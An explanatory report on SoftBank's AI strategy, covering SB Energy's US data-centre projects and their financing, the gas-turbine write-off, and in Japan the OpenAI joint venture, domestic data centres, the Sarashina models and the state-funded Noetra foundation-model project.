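SoftBank does most of its US building through SB Energy, which started in 2019 as a renewable power developer. Its part in Stargate was unsettled at first. When an analyst asked in early 2025 whether SB Energy had a contract for any of the Stargate budget, Goto said only that it might work on power generation, according to SoftBank Group's transcript. SB Energy moved into data centres later that year by buying Studio 151, an engineering and operations firm. In June 2026, SB Energy's working assets were still about 2.2 GW of solar farms and batteries in California and Texas, according to Latitude Media (2026).

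SB Energy had no data centre in operation by 19 November 2026. It had signed contracts for 8.8 GW of capacity and was building 0.8 GW of that, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of the company's stock market filing. These figures are for "IT capacity", the power available to the computers, and exclude power for cooling and other equipment.

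| Site | Planned size | Customer | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milam County, Texas | 753 MW of IT capacity | OpenAI, 15-year lease | Under construction |
| Cosmos, Austin, Texas | 50 MW of IT capacity | SoftBank affiliate, 15-year lease | Under construction |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | 10 GW site, with 8 GW of IT capacity leased | OpenAI, 20-year lease | Construction not started; first 800 MW due in 2028 |
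| France | 5 GW | None named in Son's June letter | Announced in May 2026 |

In January, OpenAI (2026) chose SB Energy to build and operate the Milam site and gave the site's size as 1.2 GW. The contracted 753 MW may cover only part of the site, or the 1.2 GW may include power for cooling. Lordstown does not appear among SB Energy's data centre projects.

At Cosmos, SB Energy is turning a former 3M campus into a data centre. The company's spokesperson repeatedly told a local newspaper that the campus would be for research and development. The company then called it a data centre dozens of times in a prospectus, Haaland (2026) reported in *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center*. According to the prospectus, the rent is about $2.5 billion over 15 years. The tenant is a SoftBank affiliate, so the rent passes from one part of the group to another.

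The French project is at a much earlier stage. In *CEO Message*, Son (2026) wrote that SoftBank would develop and operate the data centres, but he gave no cost or opening date.

SB Energy aims to have "multi-gigawatts of data centers by 2027", according to its website. Even if the company finishes both Texas projects by then, it will have about 0.8 GW. The first part of the Ohio campus is due a year later.

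### The Ohio campus

PORTS-Pike accounts for about nine-tenths of SB Energy's contracted capacity. The site is in Pike County, southern Ohio, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant owned by the US Department of Energy. The department announced the partnership on 20 March 2026, with plans for 10 GW of power generation and a 10 GW data centre. In its application for federal help with permits, SB Energy placed the data centre on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the government's property.

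OpenAI signed up as the campus's customer on 17 August and will lease about 8 GW of IT capacity for 20 years. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus, and Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment. Construction is due to run until 2032.

The first 800 MW can largely use the existing electricity network. The other 7.2 GW needs new power stations and a new high-voltage line about 50 miles long, part of a $4.2 billion transmission plan that SB Energy has agreed to fund. The long-term plan includes 9.2 GW of gas-fired generation, but the developer is so far seeking approval only for a first plant of up to about 2 GW. It hopes to start building that plant in early 2027 and operating it in the third quarter of 2028, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026).

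Permitting could delay the project. The US government has put it in a programme that coordinates federal reviews and publishes their deadlines but does not waive environmental law. Key decisions are due in late December 2026. In July, Ohio's environmental agency judged a water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information about wetlands and endangered species. The state must also approve the power plant and the transmission line.

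Japanese public money may pay for the gas plant. Machine Herald's *SoftBank to Build 10 GW Data Center* (2026), an AI-written article, reported $33.3 billion of Japanese investment in the Ohio project, almost exactly the estimated cost of the 9.2 GW of gas generation. In a 2025 trade deal, Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, with government-backed lenders providing much of the support. The plan for the US government to own the gas plant would fit that programme. However, SB Energy's prospectus, filed on 31 August, stated that nobody had yet financed or built the plant, so the Japanese money was at most a commitment at that point.

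SB Energy will not own the gas plant either. The prospectus passages quoted by Latitude Media assign the work to "an affiliate of SoftBank that is not our subsidiary". SB Energy's shareholders would therefore own a data centre business that depends on a power plant it does not control.

### Who pays for it

SB Energy expects to spend about $173 billion on data centres over roughly six years, presumably nearly all of it in Ohio. Nelson, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*, cites a New York Times estimate of up to $500 billion for the Ohio campus alone. The figures may be compatible, because SB Energy's customers supply their own servers and chips, which can cost more than the buildings and electrical systems.

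SB Energy has little of this money itself. It had about $1 billion of unrestricted cash at the end of September and $4.6 billion of debt. Over the preceding year it had raised more than $1.8 billion from SoftBank, OpenAI and the investment firm Ares, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026). Nvidia has agreed to invest $3 billion around the time SB Energy lists its shares, and the listing itself could raise another $5–7 billion. Even at the top of that range, the cash and new investment come to:

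1 + 3 + 7 = $11 billion, or about 6% of $173 billion.

Lenders will have to provide most of the rest, unless SoftBank and other shareholders put in far more. The listing could also be delayed. The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the company might wait until next year, and SB Energy was still private when it updated its filing on 19 November.

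SoftBank intends to use project finance, in which lenders are repaid from a particular project's income and have no claim on the parent company. Suppose one phase of a campus costs $10 billion, with $2 billion from shareholders and $8 billion from lenders. If all goes well, the tenant's rent pays the interest, repays the loan and leaves a profit for the shareholders. If the project fails and the lenders can sell it for only $5 billion, the shareholders lose their $2 billion and the lenders lose $3 billion, which they cannot recover from SoftBank.

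The arrangement depends on rent from OpenAI, which has agreed to pay only as SB Energy finishes each part of the campus. SB Energy estimates that its contracts will bring in $439 billion, including about $430 billion from data centres. Without SoftBank's $2.5 billion for Cosmos, the data-centre total is about $427 billion, nearly all from OpenAI. That averages roughly $21 billion a year over 20 years, although the payments would start much lower and depend on SB Energy completing the sites.

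Lenders might hesitate to rely on a young company for that much rent, so Nvidia has agreed to protect part of the investment. If OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on the lease, or fails to make required payments, the owners would look for another tenant or a buyer. If they recovered less than a guaranteed minimum, Nvidia would generally cover the difference. For example, if the minimum were $10 billion and a replacement lease were worth $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. OpenAI would then have to reimburse Nvidia, but might be unable to if it were insolvent.

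Nvidia's total liability is capped at $105 billion for the first 4.25 GW. That is about $25 billion per gigawatt, compared with the roughly $20 billion SB Energy plans to spend, so the guarantee could cover a large part of the lenders' risk. But it applies to only about half the campus. Nvidia may extend it to the rest, and if it declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026). The guarantee covers OpenAI's failure to pay. But if SB Energy finishes late, OpenAI owes no rent on the unfinished capacity, and the triggers described in Nvidia's filing would not cover the delay.

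OpenAI received warrants for shares in SB Energy, its landlord, in return for becoming the main tenant at Milam. SB Energy valued the warrants at $3.6 billion in January 2026 and $5.5 billion at the end of June. w.media's *SoftBank's AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* explains that SB Energy will treat the warrants' cost as a discount on OpenAI's rent. SB Energy's reported income from the lease will therefore be lower than the cash rent.

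### Turbines for plans that changed

SoftBank began buying power equipment well before it had decided how much it needed. By early 2026 it had reserved turbines that could generate more than 13 GW, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*. That was more than the entire gas plan for Ohio. The buyer was Silver Bands 7 LLC, a subsidiary with investment from SoftBank Group and Vision Fund 2, according to 界面新闻's *软银调整美国AI数据中心发电设备采购计划，确认5972亿日元损失* (2026).

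Ordering early made some sense because gas turbines take years to obtain, and a developer that waits for every permit may find that other buyers have taken the manufacturers' capacity. But to reserve a place in the queue, a buyer has to pay an advance that it may not get back.

SoftBank revised its orders for power generation equipment as the requirements of its US projects changed, and on 10 November it reported a loss of ¥597.2 billion ($3.73 billion). EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026) divides this into $2.85 billion of non-refundable advances and $880 million for contract changes and settlements. SoftBank had paid $9.48 billion towards the equipment by the end of September, and the advances it wrote off equal about 30% of that. It may receive up to $2.1 billion in rebates over ten years, but only if it buys more equipment and meets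 other conditions, and it has not counted the rebates as an asset.

Days before the announcement, Musk claimed that SoftBank was defaulting on turbines it did not need. SoftBank replied that this was "simply not correct at all". The reported breakdown is consistent with SoftBank's denial, because paying to change or settle a contract is different from defaulting on it. But Musk was right that SoftBank had ordered more equipment than it wanted to keep.

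### If OpenAI grows more slowly

The leases in Texas and Ohio are part of what Singh calls a financial loop between SoftBank and OpenAI. OpenAI says it will pay the Ohio rent from its revenue and from "capital raised from investors", of which SoftBank is one of the largest. Some of SoftBank's money could therefore pass through OpenAI and return to SB Energy as rent, which would look like income from an independent customer.

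Such a loop does not necessarily mean that demand is weak, because OpenAI has its own customers and a supplier can sensibly invest in a business that buys from it. The arrangement becomes dangerous if OpenAI needs new investors' money to keep paying for capacity that its customers do not use.

If OpenAI's revenue grows much more slowly than it expects and investors lower their valuation of its shares, SoftBank might need cash for the loan tied to those shares and would have less room to borrow for its data centres.

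SB Energy would run into trouble at about the same time. Lenders would be less willing to finance new phases in Ohio, which might stop. That would limit further spending, but it could leave SoftBank with land, turbines and transmission commitments for a campus smaller than planned. If OpenAI stopped paying rent on finished buildings, SB Energy would need another tenant. SB Energy's shares would probably fall, reducing the value of another SoftBank holding.

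Nvidia's guarantee would help protect the lenders, but Nvidia also has ties to OpenAI. It invests in both OpenAI and SB Energy and sells the chips that the campus will use. A slump severe enough to trigger the guarantee might also reduce Nvidia's sales and the value of those investments. The guarantee still has considerable value because Nvidia is far richer than SB Energy.

SoftBank's losses would depend on why OpenAI slows down. If customers move to Anthropic or Google, demand for computing could remain strong, and one of OpenAI's rivals might rent the Ohio campus. SoftBank would lose on its OpenAI shares but recover some of its investment in buildings. If businesses buy less AI altogether, or if the same work needs far fewer computers, SoftBank may not find another tenant at a comparable rent, and it would then lose on both the shares and the buildings.

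Goto answered part of this argument in SoftBank Group's annual review. He wrote that the company will use project loans for data centres and power, and that its financial risk will "in principle" be limited to its equity contribution. He also said the loans would not affect its loan-to-value ratio. If SB Energy borrows for the Ohio campus on those terms and OpenAI stops paying, the lenders can take the campus but cannot recover their losses from SoftBank. That is an important protection for a company planning to spend $173 billion.

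The cap does not apply to money SoftBank spends before the project loans are in place. In the turbine loss, SoftBank lost $3.73 billion, partly on equipment for a campus that had no buildings or tenants paying rent, and no project lender shared the loss. The cap also does not limit how much equity SoftBank might choose to add. If a campus were half finished and short of cash, SoftBank could walk away and lose everything it had invested, or put in more to save it. The loan terms would let it walk away, but Son's ambition to make SoftBank the leading ASI platform would make that difficult.

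The cap Goto described limits what SoftBank can lose on one failed data centre, but not what the group can lose on its OpenAI shares and the loan tied to them if OpenAI declines. A project lender cannot claim those assets, but bad news that hurts a project could also reduce their value. At Cosmos, SoftBank's affiliate is the tenant and owes the rent even if SoftBank needs the computers less than it expected.

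### Chips, robots and other purchases

SoftBank has spent much less on the other parts of Son's plan. Arm has traditionally earned its money by licensing designs to chipmakers, but in March 2026 it announced its own processor, the AGI CPU, for data centres that run AI agents. Despite its name, the chip is a general-purpose processor, not an artificial general intelligence. SoftBank did not have to buy anything to enter this business, though selling chips may put Arm in competition with its customers.

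SoftBank bought Ampere, which designs server processors based on Arm's technology, for $6.5 billion in 2025. It also owns Graphcore, a British AI chip designer that has its US engineering headquarters on the Cosmos campus.

SoftBank had yet to complete two further purchases when Goto wrote in July 2026, and he expected both to close by the end of the year. It had agreed to pay $5.4 billion for ABB's robotics business, which makes industrial robots, and $3.1 billion for DigitalBridge, a US investment firm that specialises in data centres and communications networks. AlphaSense reports that DigitalBridge would give SoftBank access to $108 billion, but DigitalBridge manages most of that money for other investors, so SoftBank cannot simply spend it on its own projects. Goto said the debts of the companies in DigitalBridge's funds would not directly affect SoftBank's credit.

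Ampere, ABB's robotics business and DigitalBridge together cost $15 billion, less than a quarter of what SoftBank has paid for its minority stake in OpenAI. These purchases give SoftBank control of all three businesses, which its stake in OpenAI does not.

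## What is SoftBank doing with AI inside Japan?

Most of SoftBank's AI business in Japan belongs to SoftBank Corp., the telecoms subsidiary that Miyakawa runs. It sells OpenAI's technology to large companies, builds data centres and trains its own language models. It also co-founded Noetra, a company the Japanese state is paying to develop an alternative to foreign models.

### From Cristal to Crystal

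Son and Altman announced their Japanese partnership in Tokyo on 3 February 2025, two weeks after the Stargate announcement. SoftBank and OpenAI would each own half of a joint venture called SB OpenAI Japan, according to Capacity's *OpenAI, SoftBank launch joint venture to bring AI agents to Japan* (2025). Son called it the Japanese version of Stargate, JST (2025) reported, although its business was selling software rather than building data centres.

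The venture's product was "Cristal intelligence", which would connect OpenAI's models to an individual company's data and computer systems. An agent with access to the company's sales records, for example, could prepare a sales forecast and send it to the right people, rather than just explain how to prepare one, as an ordinary chatbot might. The venture planned to sell the service only to major companies in Japan.

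SoftBank was to be the first customer. SoftBank Group (2025) said it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products across its companies, including ChatGPT accounts for employees. At November 2026 exchange rates, that is about ¥480 billion a year, or more than two-thirds of the ¥700 billion net profit that SoftBank Corp. hopes to earn in the year to March 2031. SoftBank Corp. also planned to automate more than 100 million workflows, but that number means little without a definition, because a workflow could be a single email or a month's accounts.

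SoftBank and OpenAI's joint venture, SB OAI Japan, started on 5 November 2025. By then its product was called "Crystal intelligence", which SoftBank (2025) described as a package of OpenAI's products with help installing them. Sales were due to begin in 2026. In February 2026, SoftBank was testing a version inside its own business and still aimed to offer it to customers that year. This version was built on Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running agents in companies.

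In late May, SoftBank still described sales as something to come. It did report a trial of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a team designed, built and tested a software system in one day. The team wrote no code themselves and only checked the specifications and results. The report suggests that programming has changed strikingly, but companies can buy Codex without Crystal, so the trial doesn't show what the joint venture adds.

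A search found no named outside customers, revenue figures or measured savings for Crystal intelligence, and no figure for how much of the $3 billion a year SoftBank has spent. In July 2026, SoftBank Corp. took on another supplier, becoming the exclusive Japanese partner of Sierra, a US company whose AI agents handle customer service.

### Finding the holes first

The joint venture's technology is also being used in computer security. On 16 June 2026, Son presented "Patching as a Service" to about 200 guests from 150 leading Japanese companies. The service uses OpenAI's models to find flaws in a client's software, and SoftBank Corp. then helps the client plan the repairs. It is intended for about 3,000 companies behind Japan's critical infrastructure.

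Son said SoftBank had a duty to defend that infrastructure. He warned that attackers were using AI to automate their work and that defenders who searched for flaws by hand would fall behind. He called for such defences again in the interview published in October.

SoftBank Corp. first tried the technology on its own systems. It runs about 1,800 and tested the roughly 700 whose source code it manages internally. According to SoftBank (2026), the tests found 10,500 vulnerabilities, or about 15 per system, and about 4,000 were serious enough to need quick repair. A telecoms company has strong reasons to keep its software secure, so if the count is accurate, other infrastructure companies probably have many vulnerabilities to fix too. But SoftBank did not say how many findings were false alarms, how many it had repaired by June or how many its existing tools would have caught.

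The service also covers slightly less than its name suggests. SoftBank describes assessment, planning and advice on carrying out repairs, which leaves much of the patching to the client. Patching may be the slowest part, since a railway or a bank cannot simply switch off an old system to change it.

### Data centres at home

SoftBank Corp.'s two main data centre sites are in Sakai, near Osaka, and Tomakomai, on the northern island of Hokkaido. It bought the land and buildings in Sakai from the electronics company Sharp in 2025 for about ¥100 billion. At the time, it planned to open a 150 MW data centre there in 2026. Under a 2023 plan, the Tomakomai site was to start with 50 MW in the year to March 2027 and later grow beyond 300 MW, with renewable electricity from Hokkaido and a state subsidy of up to ¥30 billion.

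These projects are small compared with the group's American plans. The first stages at Sakai and Tomakomai total 200 MW, a quarter of the capacity SB Energy intends to open in 2028 as the first part of the Ohio campus.

At SoftBank Corp.'s shareholders' meeting on 23 June 2026, Miyakawa said the Tomakomai data centre was still under construction. He had chosen Hokkaido partly because its cold climate reduces the electricity needed for cooling. His plans for Sakai had expanded beyond a data centre. According to SoftBank's account of the meeting (2026), the old factory will also assemble AI servers and make telecoms equipment, batteries and solar panels, with production due to start in the year to March 2028. SoftBank still described the Sakai data centre as a future project, but expects it to be one of the largest in Japan.

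In April 2026, SoftBank Corp. opened a cloud service in its data centres in eastern Japan, and it scheduled the service to open in its western data centres in October. The company runs the service itself with Oracle's software, so customers can use more than 200 Oracle services while SoftBank controls the data and operations.

Miyakawa wants to build much larger data centres in Japan. When SoftBank Corp. and its parent set up a US cloud company in July, he said in SoftBank Group's announcement that gigawatt-scale data centres in Japan would follow "as soon as preparations are in place", but he gave no site or date. Electricity is likely to be one of the obstacles, and in June 2026 SoftBank was considering an investment in TEPCO, the utility that serves Tokyo and the surrounding region. Sakai and Tomakomai are both outside TEPCO's home area, so a stake would make more sense as preparation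 for new sites near Tokyo.

### Sarashina

SoftBank Corp. has its own model developer, SB Intuitions, whose models are called Sarashina. One of them, Sarashina2-70B, has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Another, Sarashina 2-Vision, also handles images.

SoftBank Corp. says Sarashina is strong in Japanese and on Japanese customs, and offers it on the new cloud service to companies that want to keep sensitive data in Japan. SoftBank is selling the model, and its claims come without test scores to compare Sarashina with OpenAI's models. But a hospital or local government may still find a weaker model that it can run under Japanese control more useful than a better one it is not allowed to use.

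In February 2026, SB Intuitions began a joint project with Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology on the safety of high-performance language models (NICT, 2026). This appears to be the closest SoftBank comes to safety research on its own models, though such models are far from the superintelligence Son predicts.

### Noetra

SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda are the core members of Noetra, which plans to build AI models for robots, factories and vehicles. It was originally called Japan AI Foundation Model Development. In April 2026, Crypto News Australia's *Japanese Giants Unite to Build the Brain Behind the World’s Machines* reported that the founders wanted a model with a trillion parameters, with SoftBank and NEC leading the work. Noetra and its core members did not give the model's size in their joint announcement on 16 July. They said Noetra had 44 investors,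 including Hitachi, Fujitsu, Nippon Steel, the robot maker Fanuc and three of Japan's largest banks, but did not say how much of the company each one owns.

Its chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, came from SoftBank. *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* (Stan, 2026) reports that he left SoftBank to take the job, while 中财网's *日本AI机器人Noetra* (2026) describes him as still a SoftBank executive. Much of the development team consists of engineers on loan from the core members, the AI company Preferred Networks and a state research institute.

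Noetra is based on the idea that Japan has little chance of catching up in chatbots but has decades of knowledge about making things. Much of that knowledge is in factory records, sensor readings and the habits of skilled workers rather than on the web pages that language models are trained on. Noetra's "foundation model", a general model that others adapt to particular jobs, would already be able to interpret text, images and physical objects. A manufacturer could then train it on the manufacturer's own data to control a machine.

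Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) chose Noetra for the project in June, together with the state research institute AIST, which leads the more exploratory research. The first-year budget is ¥387.3 billion, according to METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026). News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* reports that public support could reach ¥1 trillion over five years. That would be about $6.3 billion, a tenth of what SoftBank has paid for its stake in OpenAI.

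If the project spends its whole first-year budget and later receives the full ¥1 trillion, the remaining four years will average:

(1,000 − 387.3) ÷ 4 ≈ ¥153 billion a year.

The later money is far from certain. NEDO, the state agency that manages the project, set the terms in its call for proposals, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026). The first contract runs only to March 2028. Outside experts review the work every year, and NEDO can change the plan, cut the budget or stop the project. The reviews begin in the first year and the call allows cuts at any time after the project starts, although the analyst firm theCUBE Research describes the first two years of funding as locked.

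METI also plans quarterly check-ins. Reviewers will compare the model's performance with developments abroad and decide whether to approve the next budget. In April, the ministry had not yet set the scores that the first model must reach. Its stated starting point is a model about as capable as the open models (ones anyone can download) that Japanese companies already use. The ministry expects Noetra to release at least one model a year.

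| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| By March 2027 | First reasoning model, for Japanese text and AI agents |
| April 2027 | Construction starts on Noetra's main computing centre |
| March 2028 | First state contract ends |
| June 2028 | The centre opens, with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips |
| By March 2029 | Model that handles text, images, video and audio |
| By March 2031 | Model that also understands space and physical properties |

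The first contract ends three months before the main computing centre opens, so the state will have to decide whether to continue before Noetra has trained anything on most of its chips. Until the centre opens, Noetra will rent computing power from Japanese providers, and its early models may be a poor guide to what it could do with the full system. The reviewers could reasonably make allowances for that, but they would then be approving the most important years of the project largely on trust.

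SoftBank may have another role in the computing centre. Miyakawa said SoftBank Corp. would supply Noetra with AI infrastructure, and 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) reported that the chips were expected to go to Sakai. Tu (2026), in *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone*, names the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn as a likely partner. If Sakai becomes the site, SoftBank would be Noetra's landlord or supplier as well as an investor in it, and some of the public money could return to SoftBank as payment for space and services. Under NEDO's rules, the agency owns any equipment costing ¥500,000 or more that a company buys for the project, so SoftBank would not simply acquire the chips at public expense.

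Noetra's progress since June has mostly been organisational. It brought in its investors, announced its partnership with Nvidia and began assembling a team. At a workshop on 17 July, its staff said they planned to have about 100 engineers and researchers in the first year, according to GENIAC (2026), METI's support programme for AI developers. They said many of these recruits would need training before joining a particular group. The first model is not due until March 2027.

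### Selling OpenAI while building an alternative

SoftBank makes money if Japanese companies buy OpenAI's models, both through the joint venture and through its stake in OpenAI. Those models are closed, so customers can use them but cannot download them or run them independently. The state is funding Noetra to reduce Japanese industry's reliance on foreign models. NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画* warns that a foreign developer's business strategy could otherwise determine how much electricity Japan's AI uses, and that foreign trade controls could affect the market. NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業* also raises concerns about continued supply and the money Japan pays abroad for digital services.

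Noetra's first model is for agents that work in Japanese, which is also Crystal's market. If the model turns out well, it could take customers from SoftBank's own joint venture. The two businesses need not compete everywhere, though. For example, a company might use Crystal to draft contracts and Noetra's model to run a welding robot.

Miyakawa said that the data held by Japanese industry would be a main source of its strength, and that Noetra should help companies use it securely within Japan. On that view, SoftBank can sell several models, and each customer can decide which work is sensitive enough to need a domestic one. This is sensible, and large companies commonly use more than one supplier. But it's unclear which product SoftBank will promote when a domestic model and OpenAI's would both do the job, and SoftBank has far more money invested in OpenAI.

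SoftBank faces some limits on what it could do with that conflict of interest. It is one of 44 investors in Noetra, and NEDO will hold the intellectual property in the main model so that no single company can keep it for itself. NEDO also plans to release the trained model to users in Japan during the project. SoftBank could more easily slow Noetra down by keeping its own best engineers on other work, which would be hard for an outsider to detect.

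The analyst firm IDC raises a wider objection in *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026), which discusses the computing platform under the heading "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence". Noetra would run on American chips, just as SoftBank Corp.'s cloud service runs on Oracle's software. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip supplier, Nvidia, said at Noetra's launch event that Japan "should not outsource its national intellectual capital", as GENIAC (2026) reported.

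Dependence on chips is less immediate than dependence on a closed model, though. If Nvidia stopped selling to Japan, the chips already in the country would still work, and companies that had downloaded Noetra's model could still run it. If OpenAI withdrew a model or raised its price, its customers would have to accept the change or switch to another model. So Noetra could give Japan some real independence even with foreign hardware, if its model is good enough for companies to choose. theCUBE Research has described the project as "¥1 trillion of very sophisticated theater", which would be hard to dispute if the model isn't good enough.

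Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 places few demands on SoftBank in any of these roles. Companies are expected to actively use AI and cooperate with government policy, but the act sets no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give guidance to the companies involved.

The state could have set stricter safety conditions for funding Noetra, whose model is meant to move machinery around people. NEDO's call for proposals required applicants to respect intellectual property, prevent technology from leaking abroad and plan for the main risks to the project, such as shortages of data or computing power. Neither the call nor the basic plan makes payment depend on safety tests of the model, although separate special terms also govern the contract. Noetra's engineers list "safety features" among their aims, and the yearly reviewers could ask about them, but that is largely left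 to the reviewers' initiative.
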